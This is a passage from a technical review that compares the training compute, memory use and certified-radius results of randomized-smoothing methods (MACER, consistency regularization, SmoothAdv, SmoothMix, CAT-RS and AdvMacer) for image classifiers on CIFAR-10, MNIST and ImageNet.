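The first term is the logarithm of an average, as in the SmoothAdv attack, rather than the average of logarithms that Gaussian augmentation minimizes. MACER and Gaussian augmentation are identical when m = 1 and λ = 0.

Zhai and colleagues' tests with λ = 0 and 16 samples indicate how much the radius term contributes. At σ = 0.5, ACR without the term was 0.515, barely above the 0.491 of Gaussian augmentation, and the best λ raised it to 0.726. At σ = 0.25, ACR was 0.416 with Gaussian augmentation, 0.488 with λ = 0 and 0.556 with λ = 12, so the term accounted for only about half of the gain. The rest must come from other training differences, such as the extra noisy copies and the longer schedule.

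### What the method costs

Each iteration runs every noisy copy forward once and backward once. Computing the radius takes only a few operations per image, so the cost is

m training passes per image.

Zhai and colleagues used m = 16 on CIFAR-10 and m = 2 on ImageNet, so each epoch takes 16 times as much computation as Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10 and twice as much on ImageNet.

SmoothAdv with ten attack steps takes 7.7 training passes per noisy copy, while MACER takes one. But the SmoothAdv models selected at σ = 0.5 and 1 used only two copies, or 15.3 passes per image. MACER uses 16 copies, or 16 passes per image, so the two methods need almost the same computation per epoch.

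The number of epochs then decides the comparison. On CIFAR-10, MACER trains for 440 epochs by default, while the other methods train for 150. On ImageNet, MACER trains for 120 epochs and the others for 90. The table combines both factors. Its figures are my own calculations, which assume that the SmoothAdv attack skips the gradients for the weights.

| Dataset | Method and setting | Training passes per image and epoch | Epochs | Training passes per image, whole run | Overhead factor, whole run |
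|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 150 | 150 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv, m = 2, T = 10 | 15.3 | 150 | 2,300 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv, m = 4, T = 10 | 30.7 | 150 | 4,600 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv, m = 8, T = 10 | 61.3 | 150 | 9,200 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10 | MACER, m = 16 | 16 | 440 | 7,040 | 47 |
| ImageNet | Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv, m = 1, T = 1 | 1.7 | 90 | 150 | 1.7 |
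| ImageNet | SmoothAdv, m = 1, T = 2 | 2.3 | 90 | 210 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | MACER, m = 2 | 2 | 120 | 240 | 2.7 |

Whether MACER saves compute therefore depends on which SmoothAdv model it replaces. At σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues compared it with a model trained with eight noise samples and ten steps, and MACER needs about a quarter fewer passes than that model. At σ = 0.5 and 1, their SmoothAdv baselines used two noise samples, and MACER needs three times as many passes as those baselines. Even if the attack code computed the unneeded weight gradients, MACER would still need about twice as many.

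On ImageNet, MACER has the highest pass count in the table, although Zhai and colleagues measured a shorter training time for it than for SmoothAdv. Pass counts don't measure how well each program uses the hardware. For instance, MACER's passes can run in parallel, whereas attack steps must run one after another.

MACER's long schedule may be partly due to its low initial learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. On CIFAR-10, the rate starts at 0.01 and first drops after 200 epochs, whereas the usual schedule starts at 0.1 and first drops after 50. A rerun with 150 epochs lost only a little ACR, so MACER can do without most of the extra epochs. Its overhead factor would be 16 with the shorter schedule.

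### Can the number of noise samples be cut?

Cutting m is the other way to reduce the cost, because compute is proportional to m. Zhai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with 1 to 16 samples and left the other settings unchanged. The last two columns give certified accuracy at σ = 0.5.

| Training | Training passes per image and epoch | ACR at σ = 0.25 | ACR at σ = 0.5 | Radius 0 | Radius 1 |
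|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 0.416 | 0.491 | 65% | 23% |
| MACER, m = 1 | 1 | 0.448 | 0.306 | 36% | 12% |
| MACER, m = 2 | 2 | 0.519 | 0.589 | 60% | 28% |
| MACER, m = 4 | 4 | 0.517 | 0.665 | 60% | 34% |
| MACER, m = 8 | 8 | 0.538 | 0.699 | 61% | 37% |
| MACER, m = 16 | 16 | 0.556 | 0.712 | 60% | 38% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. At σ = 0.5, halving the number of samples m from 16 to 8 halves the compute and lowers ACR by only 2%. Four samples keep about 80% of the gain over Gaussian augmentation, and two keep a little under half (own calculation). At σ = 0.25, two samples did as well as four.

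Training with only one sample, however, gave a much worse classifier at σ = 0.5 than Gaussian augmentation, which also uses one noisy copy. A single copy gives almost no information about the radius. If the network classifies it confidently and correctly, the estimated radius is usually above the cutoff and the penalty is zero. Misclassified images are left out of the radius term. The term therefore acts mainly on copies close to the decision boundary, where β makes its gradient steep, and this probably disrupts training more than it helps.

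With more noisy copies, the program is more likely to detect that an image has room for improvement. Suppose the base classifier is right on 95% of an image's noisy copies. Two copies will both be right 90% of the time, but 16 copies will all be right only 44% of the time (own arithmetic). When all the copies are right and the network is confident, the estimate is too high and the radius term has no effect.

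These results may understate how well small m can work. The runs at σ = 0.5 used λ = 12, the value tuned for σ = 0.25, instead of the λ = 4 that worked best at σ = 0.5. With 16 samples, this lowered ACR only from 0.726 to 0.712. With one or two samples, the radius estimate is much noisier, so weighting it heavily could lower ACR more. The ablation has no runs with a smaller λ to test this.

The ablation in the table has one run per setting, and *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* reports that MACER's released code evaluates only 500 CIFAR-10 test images by default. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 in ACR is therefore weak evidence that 16 samples are better than 8. The collapse at m = 1 is far too large to be explained by the single run or the small test set.

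In Zhai and colleagues' tests, ImageNet models trained with two samples had a higher ACR than the SmoothAdv baselines, so 16 samples are not always necessary. The ablation covers only CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show how much ImageNet models would gain from more samples.

It may also be possible to estimate the radius without sampling noisy copies of the input. *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (Zhen, 2021) proposes tracking how the noise spreads through the network's layers to get the distribution of the outputs.

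### Why MACER used three times as much memory

*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* reports that MACER used up to 9.4 GB of graphics memory in a test on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. SmoothAdv peaked at 3.0 GB, and Gaussian augmentation and consistency regularization each peaked at 2.9 GB.

The difference comes mostly from how many noisy images each program processes at once. Training stores the activations of every input until the backward pass has used them, so memory use grows with the number of inputs processed together. On CIFAR-10, MACER's released code takes 64 images at a time and runs all 16 noisy copies of each together, for a total of 1,024 inputs.

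The other methods use batches of 256 images. Consistency regularization needs two noisy copies of each image but used no more memory than Gaussian augmentation, which needs one. This suggests that its code splits the batch into smaller groups and holds only 256 noisy inputs in memory at a time. SmoothAdv's memory use fits this explanation too. If so, MACER holds four times as many inputs and uses 3.2 times as much memory, which is plausible because some memory, such as that for the weights, does not depend on the number of inputs.

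MACER therefore does not require such a high memory peak. It needs all the copies of one image together to compute their average, but it can process the 64 images in smaller groups. A program could process 16 images at a time, with 16 copies each, and add up the gradients over four such groups before updating the weights. This would take the same number of passes and lower the peak to about 3 GB (own arithmetic), although smaller groups might use the graphics card less efficiently.

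### Are attacks unnecessary?

Zhai and colleagues concluded from their results that robust training does not require adversarial training. They argued in part that MACER is faster because it only has a loop that updates the network, while adversarial training also has an inner loop that generates the attack. This is correct for a single iteration with equal numbers of noise samples, but it leaves out MACER's additional samples and epochs.

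The MACER paper also argues that adversarial training depends on a particular type of attack, so the model isn't guaranteed to resist others. This is a good argument against ordinary adversarial training but a weak one against SmoothAdv, whose models receive the same kind of certificate as MACER's, covering every attack within the certified radius.

Evidence on whether MACER outperforms SmoothAdv is mixed. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, MACER had a higher ACR than the best SmoothAdv model at every noise level on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though at σ = 1 the lead was only about 0.005. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* evaluated the released CIFAR-10 models on the full test set of 10,000 images, and the best SmoothAdv model had the higher ACR at all three noise levels. At σ = 0.5, its ACR was 0.717 and MACER's was 0.691. This comparison is more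 reliable because its test set is larger. MACER still came close without using any attack, which supports the weaker claim that attacks are not needed for a large improvement over Gaussian augmentation.

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, object that MACER needs about three times as many epochs and often gets weaker certificates, despite higher accuracy on unattacked images. Their method, AdvMacer, restores the attack and applies MACER's loss to the perturbed images. For the default CIFAR-10 schedule, the pass counts support the objection about computation. MACER uses 16 noisy copies and no attack steps, instead of two copies and ten attack steps. This takes about the same computation per epoch, but MACER trains for 440 epochs instead of 150.

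*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* raises a different objection, to the softmax approximation itself. A certificate depends only on which class wins each vote, not on how confident the network is. If a base classifier gave the correct class a probability of 51% on every noisy copy, that class would win every vote and the certified radius would be 3.8σ, the largest that certification can return. In a two-class problem with β = 16, MACER's estimate for this classifier would be only about 0.4σ (own arithmetic), so training would keep pushing the network to be more confident than the certificate requires.

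## How does consistency regularization manage with two noise samples?

Consistency regularization trains the base classifier to make the same prediction on every noisy copy of an image, since the certified radius depends on how often those predictions agree, not on how confident they are. Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin introduced it in 2020 in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. Their method makes two noisy copies of each image and penalizes the network when its predictions for them differ. It doesn't run adversarial attacks or estimate the certified radius during training. Each image takes two training passes, compared with one for Gaussian augmentation.

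### Why agreement is enough

Like MACER, Jeong and Shin split the certified error into a classification error and a robustness error, which is the share of correct predictions with a radius below the target r. They use ordinary cross-entropy to reduce the classification error. Their approach to the robustness error rests on the following argument.

1. Counting every image with a radius below r, whether or not the class is right, can only give a larger number. That number is therefore an upper bound on the robustness error.
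2. By the simplified radius formula, R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), the radius is below r exactly when pA is below Φ(r/σ). At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, this threshold is 84%.
3. If the base classifier gives the same output for every noisy copy of an image, pA is 100% and the image drops out of the count. If this holds for all images, the robustness error is zero.

Constant output is sufficient but much stronger than necessary, since 84% of the votes would be enough in the example. The bound also does not depend on the label. A network that returns "cat" for every image in the data set meets the condition, so the consistency term is only useful when combined with a loss that rewards correct answers.

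The argument does not require confident predictions, unlike the softmax approximation in SmoothAdv and MACER. Jeong and Shin took one MNIST test image, drew 10,000 noise samples and measured the margin between the log-probability of the correct class and that of the most likely other class. The network trained for consistency had smaller margins than the others, but they varied less between samples. MACER's margins spread over a far wider range. These results fit the theory, though a single image is weak evidence.

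### The loss on two noisy copies

Let p₁ to p_m be the lists of class probabilities that the network returns for the m noisy copies of an image, and let p̄ be their average. With c as the correct class, the loss for the image is

(1/m) Σ [−log pᵢ(c) + λ · KL(p̄ ‖ pᵢ)] + η · H(p̄).

The first term is the Gaussian augmentation loss, averaged over the copies. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they are identical. H is the entropy of the average prediction. It is highest when all classes are equally likely, so this term discourages the network from making its predictions agree by giving every class the same probability. Jeong and Shin normally fix η at 0.5 and adjust only λ.

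When λ and η are equal, the KL and entropy terms add up to λ times the cross-entropy between the average prediction and each noisy prediction. An earlier version of the method used this single-weight form.

The table works through some two-class cases with two noisy copies, λ = 10 and η = 0.5 (own arithmetic).

| Probability of the correct class on the two copies | Cross-entropy | λ × KL | η × entropy | Total loss |
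|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.65 | 2.52 | 0.34 | 3.51 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.51 |

In the top row, the two copies split the vote. Moving both to 0.60 leaves the average unchanged but makes both votes correct, and the loss falls by three quarters. Cross-entropy alone would fall by only about a fifth. The danger, shown in the bottom row, is that two copies that agree on the wrong class have a lower loss than two that disagree.

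Consistency regularization needs at least two noisy copies of each input. With only one, the average prediction is the same as that copy's prediction, so the KL term is always zero. That leaves only the entropy term, which just rewards confidence.

### Two training passes and no attack

One training step draws m noise samples for each image, runs the m noisy copies forward, computes the loss from their outputs and runs one backward pass through all of them. The average, the KL divergence and the entropy need only a few operations on the class probabilities, which the program has already computed. The cost is

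m training passes per image, or 2 at the default m = 2.

The formula is the same as for MACER, with 2 copies instead of 16. Jeong and Shin also used a shorter schedule, the usual 150 epochs on CIFAR-10. A full run takes 300 training passes per image, compared with 7,040 for a default MACER run and 2,300 for SmoothAdv with two noise samples and ten attack steps (own arithmetic). Jeong and Shin also measured a training time about twice that of Gaussian augmentation.

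On ImageNet, consistency regularization loses its advantage over SmoothAdv and needs slightly more computation. Both methods ran for 90 epochs, but the SmoothAdv models that Jeong and Shin selected took only 1.7 training passes per image per epoch.

### Do more noise samples help?

Jeong and Shin trained MNIST networks with two, four and eight noise samples. The last two columns give certified accuracy at σ = 1.

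| Training | Training passes per image and epoch | ACR at σ = 0.25 | ACR at σ = 0.5 | ACR at σ = 1 | Radius 0 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 0.911 | 1.553 | 1.620 | 96.4% | 32.6% |
| Consistency, m = 2 | 2 | 0.926 | 1.657 | 1.740 | 95.0% | 41.7% |
| Consistency, m = 4 | 4 | 0.928 | 1.666 | 1.756 | 94.9% | 42.7% |
| Consistency, m = 8 | 8 | 0.929 | 1.667 | 1.762 | 95.0% | 43.1% |

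At σ = 1, two samples give 85% of the ACR gain that eight samples give, with a quarter of the compute (own arithmetic). The remaining difference of 0.022 is probably real, since the ACR with two samples had a standard deviation of only 0.0017 over five runs with different random seeds. But this difference is too small to justify four times the computation. The earlier single-weight version of the loss gave similar results, with ACRs of 1.750, 1.762 and 1.771 for two, four and eight samples.

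Two copies suffice partly because two random draws are enough to estimate a variance without bias, since their squared difference is, on average, exactly twice the variance. The KL part behaves similarly when the predictions are close, except that it measures spread from the average of the copies, which makes the spread look too small when there are few of them. With two copies the estimate is about half the true value, and with eight it is about seven eighths (own derivation). A larger λ can make up for such a constant factor, but in the MNIST tests, doubling λ from 5 to 10 at m = 2 did not raise ACR. The small benefit of extra samples must therefore have another source, perhaps less noisy gradients.

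When the network classifies both noisy copies of an input correctly, MACER's radius term usually has no effect. The consistency loss uses the unsharpened probabilities, so the network can still learn from the difference if it gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on one copy and 0.70 on the other.

The ablation covers only MNIST, where every method does well. But with two samples on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, consistency regularization reached an ACR of 0.720 and MACER reached 0.589, though MACER's λ was tuned for another noise level.

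### Stability training ties noisy predictions to the clean one

Penalizing disagreement was not a new idea. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, had already combined noise at test time with stability training, an older technique for making networks robust to noisy images. Its loss for one image is

L(F(x), c) + λ · L(F(x), F(x + ε)),

where L is cross-entropy and F(x) now stands for the full list of class probabilities. The network learns the label from the clean image, and the second term pulls the prediction for the noisy copy towards the prediction for the clean one.

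Li and colleagues write that their framework adds almost no computation to training. It takes two training passes, one for the clean image and one for the noisy copy, so by pass count it needs twice as much computation as Gaussian augmentation and the same amount as consistency regularization (own arithmetic). That is still little compared with an attack that takes many steps, which is what they compared it with.

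They also state that stability training generally works better than Gaussian augmentation. Their evidence is a plot where stability training clearly raises certified accuracy, but they say only that the comparison network was trained without stability training. If that network was also trained without noise, the plot shows the benefit of training on noise, not an advantage over Gaussian augmentation.

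When Jeong and Shin compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-110, stability training no longer had an advantage. They tried five values of λ and kept the best. At σ = 0.5, stability training had an ACR of 0.521, just below the 0.525 of Gaussian augmentation, which needs half the compute. Stability training was also slightly behind at the other two noise levels. On MNIST, it was slightly ahead of Gaussian augmentation, by 0.014 at σ = 1, but well behind consistency regularization.

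Jeong and Shin's explanation is that stability training requires the network to do well on both clean and noisy images. The smoothed classifier rarely queries the network near a clean image, so doing well there doesn't increase the certified radius. The clean prediction is also a hard target for the noisy predictions to match. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on the clean image and 0.60 on each of two noisy copies. It classifies both copies correctly and its predictions on them agree, so the KL part of the consistency loss is zero, but stability training still adds a penalty of about 0.51 per copy before weighting (own arithmetic).

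Stability training was also more sensitive to its weight, λ. On CIFAR-10, every λ of 5 or more reduced its accuracy to about 10% at all three noise levels, the same as always guessing one class. Consistency regularization worked well on CIFAR-10 with λ = 10.

### What happens as λ grows

Raising λ trades accuracy on unattacked images for larger radii, at no extra compute. The table shows Jeong and Shin's results on MNIST at σ = 1, with η fixed at 0.5.

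| λ | ACR | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gaussian augmentation) | 1.619 | 96.3% | 79.8% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 1.714 | 96.0% | 81.1% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 1.740 | 95.0% | 79.9% | 41.9% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 1.720 | 93.0% | 77.1% | 42.1% | 6.7% |
| 25 | 1.226 | 73.2% | 53.9% | 27.4% | 6.5% |
| 30 | 0.846 | 44.9% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 10.6% |
| 50 | 0.456 | 15.2% | 13.8% | 11.8% | 9.8% |

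The exact value of λ matters little between 1 and 20, but training breaks down from 25 on. At λ = 50, the network is right on only 15% of the images, yet most of those have a certified radius of at least 3. The bound on the robustness error allows a network to be this consistent and still almost useless. The single-weight version did not collapse until λ = 40, where its certified accuracy was 11.3% at every radius up to 2.5. A network that labels every image as the same digit would produce this result.

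The role of the entropy part is less clear than the paper suggests. Jeong and Shin consider it important because, without it, a large λ often made the predictions nearly uniform. At λ = 5, it raises the ACR slightly, from 1.729 to 1.740. But at λ = 50, the network trained with the KL part alone still reached 1.707, while the full loss gave 0.456. A network can achieve both agreement and a confident average by returning one class for every input, so the entropy part may contribute to the collapse. On ImageNet at σ = 1, Jeong and Shin had to lower the entropy weight η from 0.5 to 0.1, so it sometimes needs tuning.

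Consistency regularization reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly at moderate λ. At σ = 0.5 and λ = 10, accuracy on unattacked images was 64.3%, compared with 65.7% for Gaussian augmentation, while certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22% to 36%.

The average hides a difference between easy and hard images. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) compared the gradients that easy and hard CIFAR-10 images produce for the network's weights, counting an image as easy if the base classifier gets more than half of its noisy copies right. The average gradient from an easy image was 0.45 times as large as that from a hard one with Gaussian augmentation, and 0.78 times as large with consistency regularization. The network trained with consistency regularization was correspondingly less reliable on hard images, a side effect they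 also found with SmoothAdv and other methods.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) train an additional network to choose a noise level for each image, and this choice also has to stay constant under noise. They added the consistency loss because it was the fastest of the competitive options. It led to a similar trade-off, slightly lowering certified accuracy at small radii and raising it at large ones.

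### Adding the term to SmoothAdv

The consistency loss can also be added to SmoothAdv, with the noisy copies centred on the attacked image. SmoothAdv already runs m noisy copies in its final update, so when m is at least 2 the loss adds almost no computation. But the attack still has to be computed, so with two noise samples and ten attack steps the total is 15.3 training passes per image, nearly eight times as many as consistency regularization alone (own arithmetic).

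On CIFAR-10, the benefit of the attack's extra compute depended on the noise level. Jeong and Shin report that the combination had an ACR of 0.816 at σ = 1, compared with 0.756 for consistency regularization alone. At σ = 0.5 the figures were 0.726 and 0.720, and at σ = 0.25 consistency regularization alone was marginally ahead. The ImageNet recipe for SmoothAdv uses a single noise sample, so the consistency term can't be added without changing the recipe. A second sample would increase its compute from 1.7 to 3.3 training passes.

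## Do later methods that combine these ideas cost less?

Later methods mostly raised the average certified radius (ACR) rather than reducing training compute. SmoothMix, CAT-RS and AdvMacer (2021–2023) each combine an attack on noisy images with a second training idea. Their attacks use two or four steps instead of the ten common in earlier CIFAR-10 models, so they need less compute than the most compute-intensive SmoothAdv settings. But on CIFAR-10 they still take roughly five to nine times as many training passes as consistency regularization.

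### SmoothMix trains on points between an image and its attacked version

*SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that a smoothed classifier can be more confident in a wrong class near an image than in the correct class at the image itself. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a smoothed classifier gave the correct class 66% of the votes for an average test image. When an attack could move the image by a distance of up to 5, it found points where a wrong class received 82%. More votes mean a larger certified radius, so the classifier predicts the wrong class across a wide region close to the image, which limits the image's own certified radius.

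SmoothMix lowers the confidence in that direction. For each training image x, one step goes as follows.

1. Draw m noise samples and run a SmoothAdv-style attack for T steps of fixed length. The only limit on the distance is the combined length of the steps.
2. Pick a random point on the half of the line between x and the attack's end point x̃ that is closer to x.
3. Give this point a target that blends the smoothed classifier's own prediction at x with equal probabilities for all classes.
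4. Train on m noisy copies of x with the true label and on m noisy copies of the mixed point with the blended target.

With u drawn evenly between 0 and ½, C classes and p̄ the average prediction at x, the mixed point and its target are

x_mix = (1 − u)x + u·x̃ and y_mix = (1 − u)p̄ + u/C.

With ten classes, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and u is 0.4, the target for that class at the mixed point is 0.58 (own calculation). Jeong and colleagues leave out the half of the line nearer x̃ because x̃ sometimes still looks like the original class.

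The attack costs 2 units per step and noisy copy, and the update then trains on two sets of m copies instead of one. The total is

m(2T + 6)/3 training passes per image,

or 9.3 at the CIFAR-10 setting of m = 2 and T = 4 (own arithmetic). The published pseudocode also runs a forward pass at the attack's end point that this setting doesn't need, which would bring the count to 10. SmoothAdv with two samples and ten steps takes 15.3 passes, but with four steps it would take only 7.3. The saving therefore comes entirely from the shorter attack, and the mixing adds to the bill.

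The attack could use even fewer steps. On MNIST at σ = 1, Jeong and colleagues varied the number of steps, T, from 1 to 8 while keeping their combined length at 8, and a single long step lowered ACR only slightly. With four noise samples, going from eight steps to one cuts the number of passes from 29.3 to 10.7. Using fewer noise samples also did little harm. With eight steps, ACR was 1.744 with one sample, 1.776 with two, 1.789 with four and 1.788 with eight, compared with 1.620 for Gaussian augmentation. Unlike consistency regularization, SmoothMix works with a single noisy copy, because its target does not depend on agreement between copies.

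A variant replaces the original image in the update with the point the attack reached after its first step. This adds an element of SmoothAdv without a second attack. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the variant raised ACR from 0.715 to 0.737 and lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 65.0% to 61.8%.

Jeong and colleagues compare SmoothMix's 0.737 with 0.720 for consistency regularization. But an earlier version of *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* had already reported 0.737 at the same noise level, using two training passes per image and a larger weight on the consistency term. That model was 59.0% accurate on unattacked images, so SmoothMix's advantage at σ = 0.5 was about 3 points of accuracy, and it used nearly five times the compute.

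### CAT-RS adapts the training loss to each image

Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) propose CAT-RS (confidence-aware training for randomized smoothing) in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*. They argue that a network should not have to classify every noisy copy of every image correctly. Some copies of a hard image may be unrecognizable, and forcing the network to fit them can harm its predictions elsewhere. With an easy image, random noise rarely produces a copy difficult enough for the network to learn from.

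The method estimates how hard an image is from the share of its m noisy copies that the base classifier gets right. It then draws a number K from a binomial distribution with m trials and that share as the success probability. The ordinary loss covers only the K copies with the lowest losses, or one copy if K is 0. If K equals m, the method adds a second loss, for which an attack searches within a distance of 1 around each noisy copy and the network trains on the worst result.

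If the network gets three of four copies right, K is 4 in only 32% of steps. In the rest, the method drops at least one difficult copy and leaves out the attack loss. The method includes the attack loss in only 6% of steps when the network gets two of four right, and in every step when it gets all four right (own arithmetic).

The published algorithm runs the attack on all copies, even when its result is not used. With the attacked copies included in the update, it again takes m(2T + 6)/3 training passes, or 18.7 at the default of four noise samples and four steps. Since K is known after the first forward pass, a program could skip the attack for images where K is below m. If half the images qualified for the attack loss, this would reduce the total to 11.3 passes (own arithmetic).

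An ablation with a smaller network, ResNet-20, at σ = 0.5 suggests that the attack contributes much more to ACR than the confidence rule. Gaussian augmentation alone gave an ACR of 0.523, and adding the attack loss for every image raised it to 0.694. Dropping difficult copies then added 0.012, and restricting the attack loss to confident images added another 0.004. Dropping difficult copies without any attack gave 0.508, slightly below Gaussian augmentation. The two small gains are uncertain because ACR was measured on 1,000 test images.

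### Where the extra hours go

Jeong, Kim and Shin published training times for CIFAR-10 on one TITAN X (Pascal) graphics card. The pass counts in the table are this report's own calculations.

| Training | Noise samples m | Training passes per image and epoch | Hours | ACR at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.424 |
| Consistency regularization | 2 | 2 | 8.7 | 0.552 |
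| SmoothMix | 2 | 9.3 | 12.5 | 0.553 |
| SmoothAdv | 4 | 30.7 | 23.1 | 0.544 |
| CAT-RS | 4 | 18.7 | 25.3 | 0.562 |
| SmoothMix | 4 | 18.7 | 33.3 | 0.558 |

They explain that CAT-RS takes about 2.9 times as long as consistency regularization because it uses twice as many noise samples and also runs an attack. The difference is larger when measured by pass count, with CAT-RS using 18.7 passes, or 9.3 times the compute of consistency regularization. Of those passes, 4 are for the original noisy copies, 4 for the attacked copies and 10.7 for the attack steps.

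The hours in the table are hard to reconcile with each other. Consistency regularization took about 4.4 hours per training pass. At that speed, excluding any attack, the weight updates would take 35 hours for CAT-RS and 17 hours for SmoothMix with two samples (own arithmetic). The reported times for both methods are shorter.

One likely reason is that some of the figures are older than others. The hours for Gaussian augmentation, consistency regularization and SmoothAdv are the same as those *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* reported in 2020, so the newer methods may have run on faster software. The 2020 SmoothAdv time was also for the best model at σ = 0.5, which used two noise samples, but the later table lists four. With four samples, SmoothAdv would take about 46 hours, which would make CAT-RS much faster than SmoothAdv instead of slightly slower.

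The 25.3 hours reported for CAT-RS probably exclude a large preparatory step. The attack loss compares the network's predictions with soft targets instead of plain labels. To produce these targets, Jeong, Kim and Shin first train another classifier with Gaussian augmentation and run it on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image. That is equivalent to 3,333 training passes per image, more than the 2,800 in the 150 epochs of CAT-RS training. At the certification speed that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, this step would take about 21 hours (own arithmetic). If the 25.3 hours included it, CAT-RS training itself would have taken only about as long as Gaussian augmentation.

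The soft targets don't depend on the final classifier's noise level, so developers can reuse them for several runs. Developers can also skip them, since using plain labels instead lowered ACR only from 0.710 to 0.701 in the ResNet-20 tests. Using two noise samples instead of four lowered ACR to 0.684, and using eight lowered it to 0.697, so there is no sign that more than four are useful.

### AdvMacer's speedup comes mostly from fewer epochs

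In AdvMacer, Liu and colleagues perturb each image with SmoothAdv's attack and then apply MACER's loss to the result. The radius term adds almost no computation, so AdvMacer takes the same number of training passes per image as SmoothAdv, m(2T + 3)/3.

Liu and colleagues trained with two attack steps on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) and with one step on ImageNet. The table compares their timings on one V100 graphics card with the pass counts for whole runs, which are this report's own calculations.

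| Dataset and noise level | AdvMacer m and T | AdvMacer passes per image | MACER passes per image | AdvMacer hours | MACER hours | Speedup by passes | Speedup by hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 and 0.5 | 8 and 2 | 2,800 | 7,040 | 15.5 | 32.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 4 and 2 | 1,400 | 7,040 | 8 | 32.8 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| SVHN | 4 and 2 | 1,400 | 7,040 | 11.4 | 48.5 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
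| ImageNet | 1 and 1 | 150 | 240 | 48 | 70 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The paper's abstract reports a speedup of 3 over MACER, but the body reports 2 to 4 in one place and 4 in others. The figure of 3 matches the ratio of epochs (440 to 150) but none of the measured times. The paper's main example is also wrong. It states that at σ = 1 AdvMacer improved ACR by 7%, from 0.518 to 0.554, while training four times faster. The paper's tables list those ACRs under σ = 0.25, where the speedup was 2.1. At σ = 1 the speedup was about 4, but ACR rose by only 3%, from 0.768 to 0.794.

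If MACER also trained for 150 epochs, it would need 2,400 passes per image. That is fewer than AdvMacer needs at the two lower noise levels, but more than the 1,400 AdvMacer needs at σ = 1. When Zhai and colleagues reran MACER for 150 epochs, training time fell from 61.6 to 21.0 hours, while ACR fell from 0.726 to 0.712 at σ = 0.5 and from 0.556 to 0.531 at σ = 0.25.

Liu and colleagues also report that, at σ = 1, AdvMacer had up to 124% higher ACR than MACER after the same training time. MACER's schedule makes this comparison favour AdvMacer. At that noise level, MACER's standard recipe leaves the radius term off for the first 200 epochs, until the learning rate first drops. Liu and colleagues' MACER run takes about 15 hours to reach that point, and AdvMacer finishes in 8 (own arithmetic). If they followed the recipe, as they state, they compared AdvMacer with a version of MACER that had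 not yet begun to maximize the radius.

AdvMacer should be about five to nine times slower to train than consistency regularization, because it needs 1,400 to 2,800 training passes per image for a full CIFAR-10 run and consistency regularization needs 300. Liu and colleagues claim that AdvMacer trains 2.5 times faster, but they give no training time for consistency regularization. For their claim to hold, consistency regularization would have to take 20 to 39 hours on a V100, although it took 8.7 hours on the older TITAN X (own arithmetic).

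AdvMacer's advantage over SmoothAdv is better supported. With the same attack steps, noise samples and epochs, adding the radius term raised ACR from 0.541 to 0.554 at σ = 0.25, from 0.735 to 0.742 at σ = 0.5 and from 0.758 to 0.794 at σ = 1. ACR also rose on SVHN and ImageNet. The ImageNet models used only one noise sample, a setting at which MACER failed on CIFAR-10. AdvMacer may have worked with one sample because it gave the radius term a weight of 2 on ImageNet instead of 12.

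These scores come from only 500 test images. At σ = 0.5, each ACR has a standard error of about 0.035 (own arithmetic). Testing both models on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but a gain of 0.007 is still weak evidence. The scores for competing methods also call for caution, because Liu and colleagues measured an ACR of 0.626 for SmoothMix at σ = 1, while Jeong and colleagues reported 0.773 on the full test set.

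### Higher radii for more compute

The next table compares ACRs on the full CIFAR-10 test set, so it excludes AdvMacer. For SmoothMix, it shows the better of the two variants at each noise level. I calculated the pass counts myself, and they omit the soft targets of CAT-RS.

| Training | Training passes per image, whole run | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency regularization | 300 | 0.552 | 0.720 | 0.756 |
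| SmoothMix, m = 2 | 1,400 | 0.553 | 0.737 | 0.773 |
| SmoothAdv, selected models | 2,300 to 4,600 | 0.544 | 0.717 | 0.790 |
| CAT-RS, m = 4 | 2,800 | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.815 |

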